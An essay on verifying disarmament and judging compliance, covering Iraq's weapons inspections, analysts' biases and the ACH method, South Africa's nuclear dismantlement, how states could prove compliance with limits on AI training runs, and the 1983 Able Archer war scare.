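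Early in 2002, as American and British accusations grew, Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers. In the correspondence that Braut-Hegghammer read, officials objected that this might break non-proliferation rules, expose former suppliers and disclose details of missiles still in service, but none said it would reveal a current weapons programme.

In November the Security Council found Iraq in breach of its obligations and demanded a new declaration within weeks, covering both the older programmes and everything since 1998. Iraq produced thousands of pages. Because much of its equipment had both civilian and military uses, its officials worried that an innocent activity might look like a violation, and in places they removed historical information that Iraq had declared before. Critics then accused Iraq of withholding information.

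The Iraqi government ordered its staff to admit inspectors even when no Iraqi escort was present. It also told them never to mention nerve gas in any communication, because Iraq had none and its leaders wanted to avoid a misunderstanding. Outsiders interpreted such measures as an attempt to clean up the sites.

Iraqi officials and scientists also did not always follow orders from the top. The head of Iraq's monitoring directorate spent hours pleading with his staff to cooperate, and some still refused. Some people kept centrifuge designs and other documents, in some cases buried in their gardens, because they hoped to sell them or expected the regime to fall. Saddam and other senior officials repeatedly asked subordinates to confirm that Iraq had no active weapons programmes. Braut-Hegghammer thinks these leaders were struggling to control their own scientists, but an eavesdropper might have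 thought they were interested in having a programme. After 1998 some scientists proposed new weapons work, and their superiors told them that UN resolutions forbade it.

The last inspections began in late 2002. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear questions. Blix recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and supply people to interview. Iraq investigated the American claims about aluminium tubes, magnets and uranium, and gave the agency its answers. Braut-Hegghammer says the agency took weeks to report them. Iraqi officials also suggested ways to resolve the open questions about the weapons destroyed in 1991, and Blix thought these could have worked within months, perhaps weeks. The inspectors found one real breach, missiles that flew about 30 kilometres beyond the permitted range, and began having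 them dismantled. The invasion began in March 2003.

### How much a clean inspection proves

How far a fruitless search should lower suspicion depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *P* be the probability of hidden weapons before the inspections, and *d* the chance that a single inspection would find them if they were there. After *n* independent inspections that find nothing, the probability is

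$$P_n=\frac{P(1-d)^n}{P(1-d)^n+1-P}$$

The numerator is the chance that the weapons exist and every inspection misses them. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that no weapons exist. The table starts from a probability of 0.80 and shows how much the result depends on *d*.

| Chance that one inspection finds hidden weapons | After 5 clean inspections | After 10 clean inspections |
|---|---|---|
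| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If *d*, the chance that an inspection detects existing weapons, is 0.3, seventeen clean inspections bring the probability that Iraq has weapons below 1 per cent, though never to zero. An analyst who thinks that Iraq's concealment is perfect sets *d* at 0 and learns nothing from inspections, however long they continue. The CIA went further and treated years of fruitless searches as evidence that Iraq was hiding its weapons well.

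The formula also explains part of the cheater's dilemma. Each time Iraq admitted something that the inspectors had missed, analysts had reason to lower their estimate of *d*, which made later clean inspections less convincing. In the table, cutting *d* from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the suspicion that remains after ten clean inspections from 10 per cent to 58 per cent.

Inspections are not independent if they all miss the same places. Suppose there is one chance in five that any hidden weapons are in buildings the inspectors can never enter. Starting again from 0.80, the probability that Iraq has weapons cannot fall below 0.44, even if a thousand inspections elsewhere find nothing. This is why access to a few sensitive sites, including Saddam's palaces, mattered so much.

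### Was Saddam bluffing, or protecting himself?

For years, the usual explanation for Iraq's obstruction was that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he might still have weapons. Some direct evidence supports this. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Saddam told the FBI after his capture that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing. UN inspectors had suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq did not want its neighbours to see how weak it was.

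Pauly found no new evidence for this in the Iraqi records and thinks a simpler motive fits them better. Iraq did not want to confess to the governments that were punishing it, so it repeatedly admitted what it believed they already knew and kept quiet about the rest. Recordings of what Saddam told his advisers in the 1990s also deserve more weight than an explanation he gave as a prisoner.

A different explanation is that Saddam obstructed inspections to protect his own life. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved his palaces or the security organisation that guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recorded meetings, Saddam's officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

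American officials could reasonably have found the pattern of obstruction suspicious, because the organisation that protected Saddam also had the job of concealing the weapons programmes. If weapons had survived, its buildings were the right place to look for them. But Iraq was likely to obstruct inspectors there whether or not it was hiding weapons, so the obstruction could not show whether it had any.

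Fear for Saddam's safety explains well why Iraq blocked visits, but not why it destroyed its weapons in secret or left things out of its declarations. The cheater's dilemma explains the secrecy and omissions better. Deliberate ambiguity may have played some part, but the Iraqi records support it less than the other two explanations, and it is hard to reconcile with Iraq's frantic cooperation in early 2003.

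### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq's problem is common in arms control. In their mathematical model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack. These two conditions set a minimum and a maximum level of openness. If the minimum is above the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal that both would keep. The minimum rises when the monitored state could arm quickly or gain a great deal by arming, and when forbidden equipment looks like civilian equipment. The maximum falls when the places to be monitored also hold other secrets.

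They argue that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. They say inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington were possible, because the Iraq Survey Group later managed such a search at modest cost. But the survey group worked in an occupied country whose government had already fallen. The model also leaves out false accusations, since its monitoring state can miss cheating but never mistakes innocent activity for cheating. If false alarms are possible, a state has another reason to fear openness, because inspectors may find something innocent that looks incriminating. Iraqi officials feared this when they edited their declaration.

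### Would proof have ended the punishment?

Sanctions give a state a reason to comply only if it believes that compliance will end them. Pauly argues that steps that make a threat more convincing tend to make the promise to end sanctions less convincing, and he calls this the assurance dilemma. A state that faces several demands may meet one and still be punished over the others. It may also satisfy one accuser while another keeps up the pressure, or confess and have its confession used to justify further punishment.

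Suppose Saddam thought that sanctions were certain to continue if he kept silent and 95 per cent likely to continue if he confessed everything. Confessing would then have gained him a 5 per cent chance of relief, in return for admitting to serious crimes. A harsher threat would not have given him more reason to confess unless it also made relief after a confession more likely.

The recordings suggest that Saddam did think this way. In August 1991 he complained that he had given the Americans everything and had not received "even a piece of bread". In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he ended cooperation. Shortly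 before the break he assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw," because he was worried that even they might not believe him.

Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam let the inspectors return in November 2002, when he had little reason to expect any reward. The threat of invasion alone seems to have persuaded him, but by then he had no weapons left to give up.

Better proof might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think the Bush administration acted mainly against the threat of Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and those who think it wanted to preserve American dominance. Proof of disarmament would have mattered much more if the first group is right. Pauly reports that in March 2003 President Bush said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left the country. Saddam also greatly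 overestimated the CIA's ability to spy, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If he thought his accusers already knew the truth, he had less reason to work at proving it.

### Why inspectors believed South Africa

South Africa also hid its past and destroyed records, yet it eventually persuaded the inspectors. In November 1989 President F. W. de Klerk secretly ordered the country's six nuclear weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It did not mention the bombs, and the inspectors did not ask what the uranium had been for. Waldo Stumpf, who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, later explained that the government had kept quiet because it feared the public would see the country as "another Iraq".

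De Klerk announced in March 1993 that South Africa had once had a nuclear arsenal. The agency added weapons experts to its team, checked the records of uranium passing between the corporation and the arms manufacturer, and watched the South Africans make two test shafts in the Kalahari unusable. In August 1994 it confirmed that the arsenal had been dismantled. Some uranium was still unaccounted for, probably because South Africa had estimated the contents of its waste drums instead of measuring them. Inspectors had every drum opened and its contents measured, and the agency did not reach its final conclusion until 2010.

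South Africa had much better physical evidence than Iraq. It had melted down the uranium from its bombs and kept it, so inspectors could measure it and compare the total with what its plants should have produced. Iraq had burned, blown up or buried the material it needed to show inspectors.

Politics also helped South Africa. De Klerk could say that his country had broken no treaty, because it had built and dismantled its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas almost everything Iraq admitted was another breach of Resolution 687. South Africa was also ending apartheid, the main reason for the sanctions against it, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American sanctions on the day it completed its accession to the treaty. The agency could then spend years examining the waste drums without anyone threatening war, while the United States treated similar gaps in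 Iraq's accounts as signs of hidden stocks. The two cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to say how much the uranium alone would have achieved.

### What could a state accused of a hidden AI project show?

Inspectors could count AI chips much as they measured South Africa's uranium. A government accused of hiding a data centre could open the building, produce purchase records and let inspectors match serial numbers. If the agreement limits only how many chips a state may own, this evidence could do much to clear the government.

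If the agreement limits training runs, the natural evidence is the computers' logs. But an operator can delete or alter logs, and an honest company may have thrown old ones away to save storage. At a site with 10,000 H100s, two days of missing logs could conceal a violation of the strictest proposed limit, 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The same gap would hardly matter under the loosest limit, which such a site would need about four years to reach. A very low limit would therefore make it harder for an innocent state to prove that it complied.

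Trained models are even harder to account for. A government could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors, but they would have no way of knowing whether it had kept a copy on another drive, because they can't check for copies the way they can weigh uranium.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe for secret military computing because the chips look like civilian ones and sit beside other secrets, such as weapons designs or intercepted messages. A government might refuse inspectors entry to protect those secrets or to hide a forbidden project, and outsiders could not tell which, as with Saddam's palaces. American and Soviet negotiators reduced a similar problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At one missile plant, they agreed to use a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. An equivalent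 for AI would have to measure the size of a training run without revealing its purpose.

A state that may need to clear itself should preserve its logs from the start, in a form it cannot secretly change, and should retire chips only with inspectors present. The agreement should also state in advance what happens to a government that admits an old violation. If admitting a violation carries the same penalty as being caught, officials who discover a forbidden run by their predecessors will have the same reasons for secrecy as Hussein Kamil.

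## Which errors of judgement turn doubt into a finding of guilt, and can they be corrected?

Iraq gave foreign analysts good reason to be suspicious, but three habits of thought helped lead them to count even its denials and the inspectors' empty searches against it. Confirmation bias means seeking, noticing and crediting evidence that fits what one already believes. Mirror imaging means assuming that a foreign government reasons and behaves as one's own would. The third is expecting denial and deception, which lets an analyst treat missing evidence as evidence of hiding. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, and Robert Jervis, a political scientist, did much to explain how these habits affect intelligence work. Heuer turned laboratory psychology into advice for analysts, and Jervis studied the CIA's failures over Iran in 1978 and Iraq in 2002.

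### Confirmation bias

Analysts usually start work on a problem when the evidence is thin, and their first impressions tend to last. Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) describes an experiment in which psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The psychologists told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. Even after the psychologists explained that the feedback had nothing to do with their answers, the participants kept much of their false impression of how well they had done. Analysts may likewise go on believing what a fabricator reported after their agency withdraws the reports.

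More information does not necessarily make judgements more accurate. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) discusses an experiment in which experienced horse-racing handicappers received between 5 and 40 items of information about each race. With more information, they became more confident, but their predictions were no more accurate.

The bias can also affect what an agency collects. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers worldwide to look for information about Iraq's weapons programmes. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) contrasts this with British practice in the Second World War. When British intelligence heard of a possible new German weapon, it asked other agents neutral questions so that they would not learn what answer it expected. The CIA apparently took no such precaution, and its officers had little reason to report that a well-placed source had seen nothing.

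Analysts also took evidence that fitted their view as evidence against other views. Iraq bought dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, through front companies. Many analysts thought this pointed to forbidden weapons, but Iraq also used front companies to import legitimate goods.

Jervis thinks it is reasonable for analysts to interpret evidence in light of what they already believe. American intelligence intercepted Iraqi orders to remove all traces of forbidden weapons from military bases. He points out that analysts would have interpreted the same orders very differently if they had come from Canada, and rightly. The mistake is to use a prior belief to interpret ambiguous evidence and then count that evidence as independent support for the belief.

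Suppose an analyst puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of a state having a hidden programme, then receives a message that a guilty and an innocent state would be equally likely to send. The odds should stay at 3 to 1. If the analyst decides that the message is probably incriminating because the state is probably guilty, and multiplies the odds by 3 for that reason, they become 9 to 1. A second such message, treated the same way, brings them to 27 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent, although neither message contained any information about guilt.

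### Mirror imaging

Mirror imaging can lead an analyst to miss a weapons programme. In 1977 American agencies saw what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against which a bomb would be useful. The site was real, and South Africa went on to build six bombs. In 1998 experts assumed that India's new government would not test nuclear weapons because it feared American sanctions, and the tests surprised Washington. Neither country had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since neither had joined it at the time, but the same reasoning could easily lead analysts to miss a violation.

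Analysts can make a false accusation if they assume that any innocent government would cooperate fully. Many officials thought Saddam Hussein would have done so if he had nothing to hide, since refusing made an invasion almost certain. But as Jervis notes, Saddam's behaviour was hard to understand even if he did have weapons, because keeping them was likely to end his rule and his life. Since his obstruction was strange either way, it was weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed.

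A related error is to explain other people's conduct by their character and one's own by circumstances. Heuer found that the CIA's Soviet specialists tended to attribute Chinese actions to national character and Soviet actions to the constraints on Soviet leaders, while its China specialists tended to do the opposite. If a government refuses an inspection to protect an unrelated military secret, a rival may attribute the refusal to dishonesty.

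Knowing a country better should help, but Jervis doubts it would have been enough in Iraq's case. Governments in the region, which knew Iraq much better, reached the same basic conclusion as Washington. American and British analysts tried to see the world as Saddam saw it. They correctly inferred that he had strong reasons to want weapons, but wrongly assumed that he saw the United States as his main enemy.

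### When is it reasonable to suspect deception?

Some states do hide forbidden weapons successfully. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned it, without Western governments knowing. Albania's chemical weapons also escaped detection. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, Heuer advises analysts not to dismiss deception merely because they see no sign of it. A well-planned deception should leave few signs, so their absence is only weak evidence of honesty.

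Heuer warned in 1981 that once an analyst assumes deception, the hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation". He thought the idea was attractive because it makes confusing facts look like the result of a single plan, when the real cause may be a blunder, a disobeyed order or a quarrel between departments. Successful deceptions are also easier to remember than the many occasions when nobody attempted one.

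Heuer cites a study by Barton Whaley of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. In ten of them, one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets of plans that were fake and rejected four of the five that were genuine. Ten wartime cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show that recipients often suspected the wrong documents. Heuer thinks this happens because a suspicious analyst tends to discard whatever does not fit existing beliefs. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack, but he came to make peace.

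Jervis criticises the Iraq analysts for assuming deception when they needed to test for it. An analyst who assumes perfect concealment learns nothing from a fruitless search, as the inspection figures for Iraq showed. Finding nothing could make a secret programme more probable only if an innocent state would usually leave some suspicious traces and a guilty one would take more care to remove them. An analyst who thinks a site looks "too clean" therefore needs evidence of what honest sites normally look like.

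To make the hypothesis of a hidden programme testable, analysts must say in advance what the programme would need and which of those things they could expect to see. When something expected is missing, Heuer's chapter offers four possible explanations: it did not happen, it could not normally be observed, it was hidden, or nobody looked for it. For example, trucks making biological weapons should have had safety equipment. The agencies had no sign of any, but did not treat this as a problem for Curveball's story. They also cited Iraqi code words as a sign of biological work, although Iraq had not used code words to conceal its purchases of biological equipment.

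Analysts could also test their belief that Iraq was deceiving them by looking for recent cases in which it had tried to hide something and failed. Jervis says they had no series of such cases to support the belief, which came largely from Iraq's conduct in the early 1990s.

The three errors reinforce each other. An analyst assumes that an innocent state would admit inspectors, so a refusal looks like guilt. The agency then asks its sources for signs of a hidden programme and receives some ambiguous ones. When inspectors get in and find nothing, the analyst concludes that the state is good at hiding things, so by then neither cooperation nor refusal could clear it.

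### Trials of a method for comparing explanations

Heuer's best-known remedy is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst sets aside items that fit every explanation, since they don't help to choose between them, then tries to disprove the explanations and provisionally prefers the one with the least evidence against it.

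In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training, and the rest worked as they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures for how common each fact was in each tribe. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. Given these base rates and the evidence, the best answer was the second-largest tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

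| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts best distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Relied only on supporting evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Training in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made analysts pay more attention to which evidence was useful, but they chose the right tribe no more often. Far fewer of them used the base rates, which the ACH table has no place for. This is a serious fault in a method for assessing treaty violations, because ignoring a low base rate can easily lead analysts to accuse an innocent state.

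*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. The untrained group was slightly more accurate than the group trained in ACH. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61 per cent. Both papers draw on one experiment, so they do not count as two independent failures of ACH. Martha Whitesmith tested the method on an intelligence scenario in 2019 and also found that it did not reduce confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues report that in an earlier trial with 24 people, ACH reduced the bias in those without analytical experience but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with.

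None of this shows how ACH would perform in a dispute like the one over Iraq. The British analysts were young, with about 14 months' experience on average, and had just learned the method. The experimenters also told them that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so they did not need to consider deception.

The method has another weakness if deception is possible. A hypothesis that a state is hiding everything perfectly is consistent with almost any evidence, so little counts against it and it may appear the most likely. Heuer's chapter suggests estimating how probable each item of evidence would be under each explanation. This would remove the advantage, because an explanation that fits every possible outcome cannot make all of them highly probable.

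### Are real intelligence judgements overconfident?

The Iraq Estimate was far too confident, but intelligence analysts are not always overconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would occur from those that would not. They were also well calibrated, so events they gave a 75 per cent chance, for example, happened about 75 per cent of the time. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy.

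This result offers limited reassurance about compliance judgements, because the forecasts concerned events whose outcomes people could later check. A judgement that a state has a hidden weapons programme may go unchecked for decades, so analysts have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Analysts can also mislead readers by the words they choose. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Half a century later, readers of British assessments on Iraq thought that "likely" and "probable" meant slightly different things, but the drafters had used them interchangeably.

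Stating probabilities as numbers would remove this particular confusion and also seems to preserve information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that rounding them into a few broad categories, such as those used in verbal scales, made them less accurate. But an analyst who had counted Curveball as four witnesses would still have given too high a figure, because stating a judgement as a number doesn't correct the reasoning behind it.

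### Team B

Intelligence agencies sometimes ask a separate group to attack their conclusions, hoping to expose assumptions they no longer notice. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed panels of outside experts to review the secret evidence on Soviet strategic forces. Critics had complained that the agencies underestimated the Soviet threat, and the agencies had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. The panel on Soviet aims, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did.

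Team B reasonably accused the agencies of mirror imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. But the panel mistakenly treated missing evidence as a sign of hiding. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet it called the absence of such a system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. It also expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the true number.

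The agencies' December 1976 Estimate was more pessimistic about Soviet aims than earlier ones, though historians disagree about how much of the change was due to Team B. The exercise shows that a challenge can introduce bias as well as expose it. If all the challengers are inclined to find guilt, they test only whether the agency has missed a violation. A fair exercise would also assign a capable group to make the best case that the accused state is complying. No such group challenged the prevailing view of Iraq in 2002.

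Heuer's proposal for a permanent staff to look for deception carries a similar risk. He observed that people whose job is to watch for something tend to overestimate how likely it is, and a deception staff would probably do the same. He also argued that giving warning signs more weight in all cases would produce more false alarms. He was responding to the political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi, who found that officials had discounted signs of preparation before five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, because they did not expect an attack. Heuer objected that Ben-Zvi had not examined cases in which officials were right to discount such signs.

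Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because many of their causes are dilemmas with no solution. Jervis likewise thinks better analysis of Iraq would have lowered the agencies' confidence but not reversed their conclusion. Reducing false certainty is still worthwhile, because a government that knows its evidence is weak has more reason to let inspectors continue.

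Analysts have to revise their judgements when the inspectors report. In early 2003 inspectors in Iraq found nothing at a supposedly important biological weapons site, and they saw the aluminium tubes being made into rockets. Neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their estimates. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, suggests that American analysts had realised war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped examining the evidence seriously. He thinks the same may have happened in Britain, but calls this a conjecture and adds that the Iraq case showed how a plausible explanation can be wrong.

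## Did Soviet leaders take a NATO exercise for an attack in 1983?

In the exercise Able Archer 83, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters across Europe rehearsed the steps for using nuclear weapons in a war with the Soviet Union. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians still disagree about whether leaders in Moscow suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The evidence now available suggests that the top leaders did not, although some of their commanders took unusual precautions. Preparing for a war and practising for one can look much alike from outside, so Soviet intelligence officers had the same difficulty as treaty monitors, although no treaty was at issue.

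### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages and few troops move. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, NATO's annual series of larger manoeuvres. In the script, as the historian Simon Miles summarises it in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), proxy wars in the Middle East draw in the superpowers, and on 4 November Soviet troops invade West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO fires nuclear weapons at cities in Eastern Europe, and when this fails to stop the invasion, it launches an all-out attack.

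For the 1983 exercise, NATO changed its procedures and message formats for releasing nuclear weapons. Earlier scripts began with its forces already at General Alert, the highest state of readiness, but this time messages moved imaginary forces up to that level in stages, as real ones would move in a crisis. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence during Autumn Forge. But the White House kept President Reagan and other senior officials out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

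Relations were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and in October the United States invaded Grenada. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet specialists thought could reach their targets in five or six minutes. Soviet troops had entered Czechoslovakia under cover of exercises in 1968, so Soviet planners could have assumed NATO would do the same.

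### Project RYaN

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, began a project called RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack") to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Analysts proposed hundreds of signs for officers abroad to watch for. Some were military, such as more frequent maintenance of nuclear missiles. Others were civilian, including full car parks at government offices, blood drives, museums closing to move their collections, large transfers of money to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock.

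The fullest American account of how this worked is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that reviewed hundreds of secret documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. In February 1983 Moscow told KGB stations in NATO countries to report on RYaN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Regular empty reports could have shown Moscow how often nothing was happening, but officers in London who did not believe an attack was coming sent alarming material anyway, to satisfy Moscow.

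In March 1984 the KGB's London station sent Moscow a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise it had read about in a British newspaper. It also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on its list of warning signs, and Moscow praised that report as especially interesting. The station's reports usually left out their sources and any context, so headquarters could take them as confirmation of its fears and ask for more, which the board called a "self-reinforcing cycle".

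The length of the list made the problem worse. The final version, which the KGB completed only in 1986, had 292 indicators. Suppose each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any fortnight for innocent reasons. An officer who checked them all would find about 15 warning signs every fortnight even if nobody was planning an attack. Moscow could learn something from the number of signs only if it knew how many to expect in peacetime.

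The reports about blood donors and cruise missiles came four months after Able Archer, so they cannot have caused alarm during it. Miles also found that RYaN was far from finished in 1983. The KGB wanted a computer system to weigh the signs of an attack and had asked a research institute to develop it. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be taken. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought the project a waste of time. A senior Communist Party official later urged scepticism about any such system, noting that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks.

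Miles makes a good case that Soviet leaders would not have launched missiles on RYaN's advice. He is less persuasive when he argues that the project had no effect on their mood, because officers abroad could send alarming cables without a working computer. According to the board, officers in London had already sent some by the summer of 1983.

### The case for a real scare

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, was the first to suggest that Able Archer had frightened Moscow. He recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November in which Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on an alert at American bases and to look for signs of an impending nuclear attack.

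American eavesdroppers had separately picked up signs of a Soviet alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, described the intercepts in a January 1989 memorandum, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). On 2 November Soviet commanders in East Germany ordered each fighter-bomber regiment to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment received the order, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. According to a later report, a Soviet air army in Poland had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

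The board found that Soviet crews had also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November some Soviet air units stopped all flights except reconnaissance, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board concluded that in 1983 the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It was more cautious about the exercise itself, saying the Soviets were genuinely worried but the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge". American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

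The board mainly criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984, in which analysts had confidently concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. It thought the analysts should have set out several explanations for Soviet behaviour, including propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin and real fear, and then estimated how likely each one was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. This procedure lets a government take a dangerous possibility seriously without treating it as proven.

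Nate Jones, who directed the National Security Archive's work on freedom-of-information requests, has made the fullest public case that the danger was real. The National Security Archive (2025) also cites a February 1984 article in a confidential Soviet military journal. Its author complained that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that it was hard to tell training from preparation for a large-scale attack. This is good evidence that Soviet officers found the exercises ambiguous, but it does not show that they expected an attack in November.

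### The case for calm

Miles used archives in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Russia, and interviews that former Soviet officials gave after the Cold War. East German military intelligence knew the script for Able Archer in advance and noted that the nuclear phase reflected the aims of the exercise rather than NATO's view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak report on the exercise is little more than a page long. Soviet officers could listen to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

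Several officials who would have known about a scare denied there was one. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension but said nobody had thought an American strike likely. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, said the exercise had never come to the committee's attention. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down in September, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business.

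Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The East German defence minister's calm briefing on the exercise, which Miles cites, is dated 14 September, so it shows what officials expected, not how they reacted in November. Retired generals also had reason to deny that they had panicked. Miles argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise's simulated war turned nuclear, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. But the board dated the return to normal to 11 November, and Perroots recalled that satellite photographs showed armed Soviet fighters on alert around 9 November.

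The Politburo's behaviour is more useful evidence. Leaders who feared an attack would very probably have met, as they had over the airliner, while calm leaders would have had no reason to. General Secretary Yuri Andropov was too ill to attend meetings and might have taken decisions from his sickbed, but his bodyguards said that nobody made an emergency visit to him. A limited alert by air units is much less informative. Commanders who feared an attack would have ordered one, but commanders might also have ordered one as a precaution during a large exercise or to show NATO that they were ready.

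Both sides could be partly right. The intercepts show that Soviet air forces took the exercise more seriously than earlier ones, but the evidence from Moscow gives little reason to think that the people who could order a nuclear strike were considering one.

### Is the near-war story itself a worst-case reading?

Miles shows that four early published accounts of the scare all came from Gordievsky, and that many later authors relied on them. Historians could mistake one witness for several, as readers of the Iraq Estimate did with Curveball. Researchers have not found the November telegram in any archive open to them, and no known document connects RYaN with Able Archer. Gordievsky never believed an attack was coming. The intercepts are independent of Gordievsky, who did not know about the air alert, but they cover only the actions of the air forces and do not show what Soviet leaders feared.

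The reporting on Perroots's memorandum also shows how an inference can come to be repeated as fact. One squadron in East Germany asked permission to fly without its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never carried before. When the memorandum became public, *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reported that the Soviet Union had put fighter-bombers "loaded with nuclear bombs" on alert in East Germany. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) replied that the memorandum did not prove this. Miles is right about that squadron, though the helicopter flights and the intercept about Poland make it plausible that some units were handling nuclear weapons.

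Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles's research in *Article Review 1024*, cautions that American files can show what American officials thought Soviet leaders believed, but that even a high-level American report may be wrong about what those leaders did believe. The same caution applies to Miles's own sources, since East German and Czechoslovak officials did not necessarily know what the Soviet General Staff was thinking.

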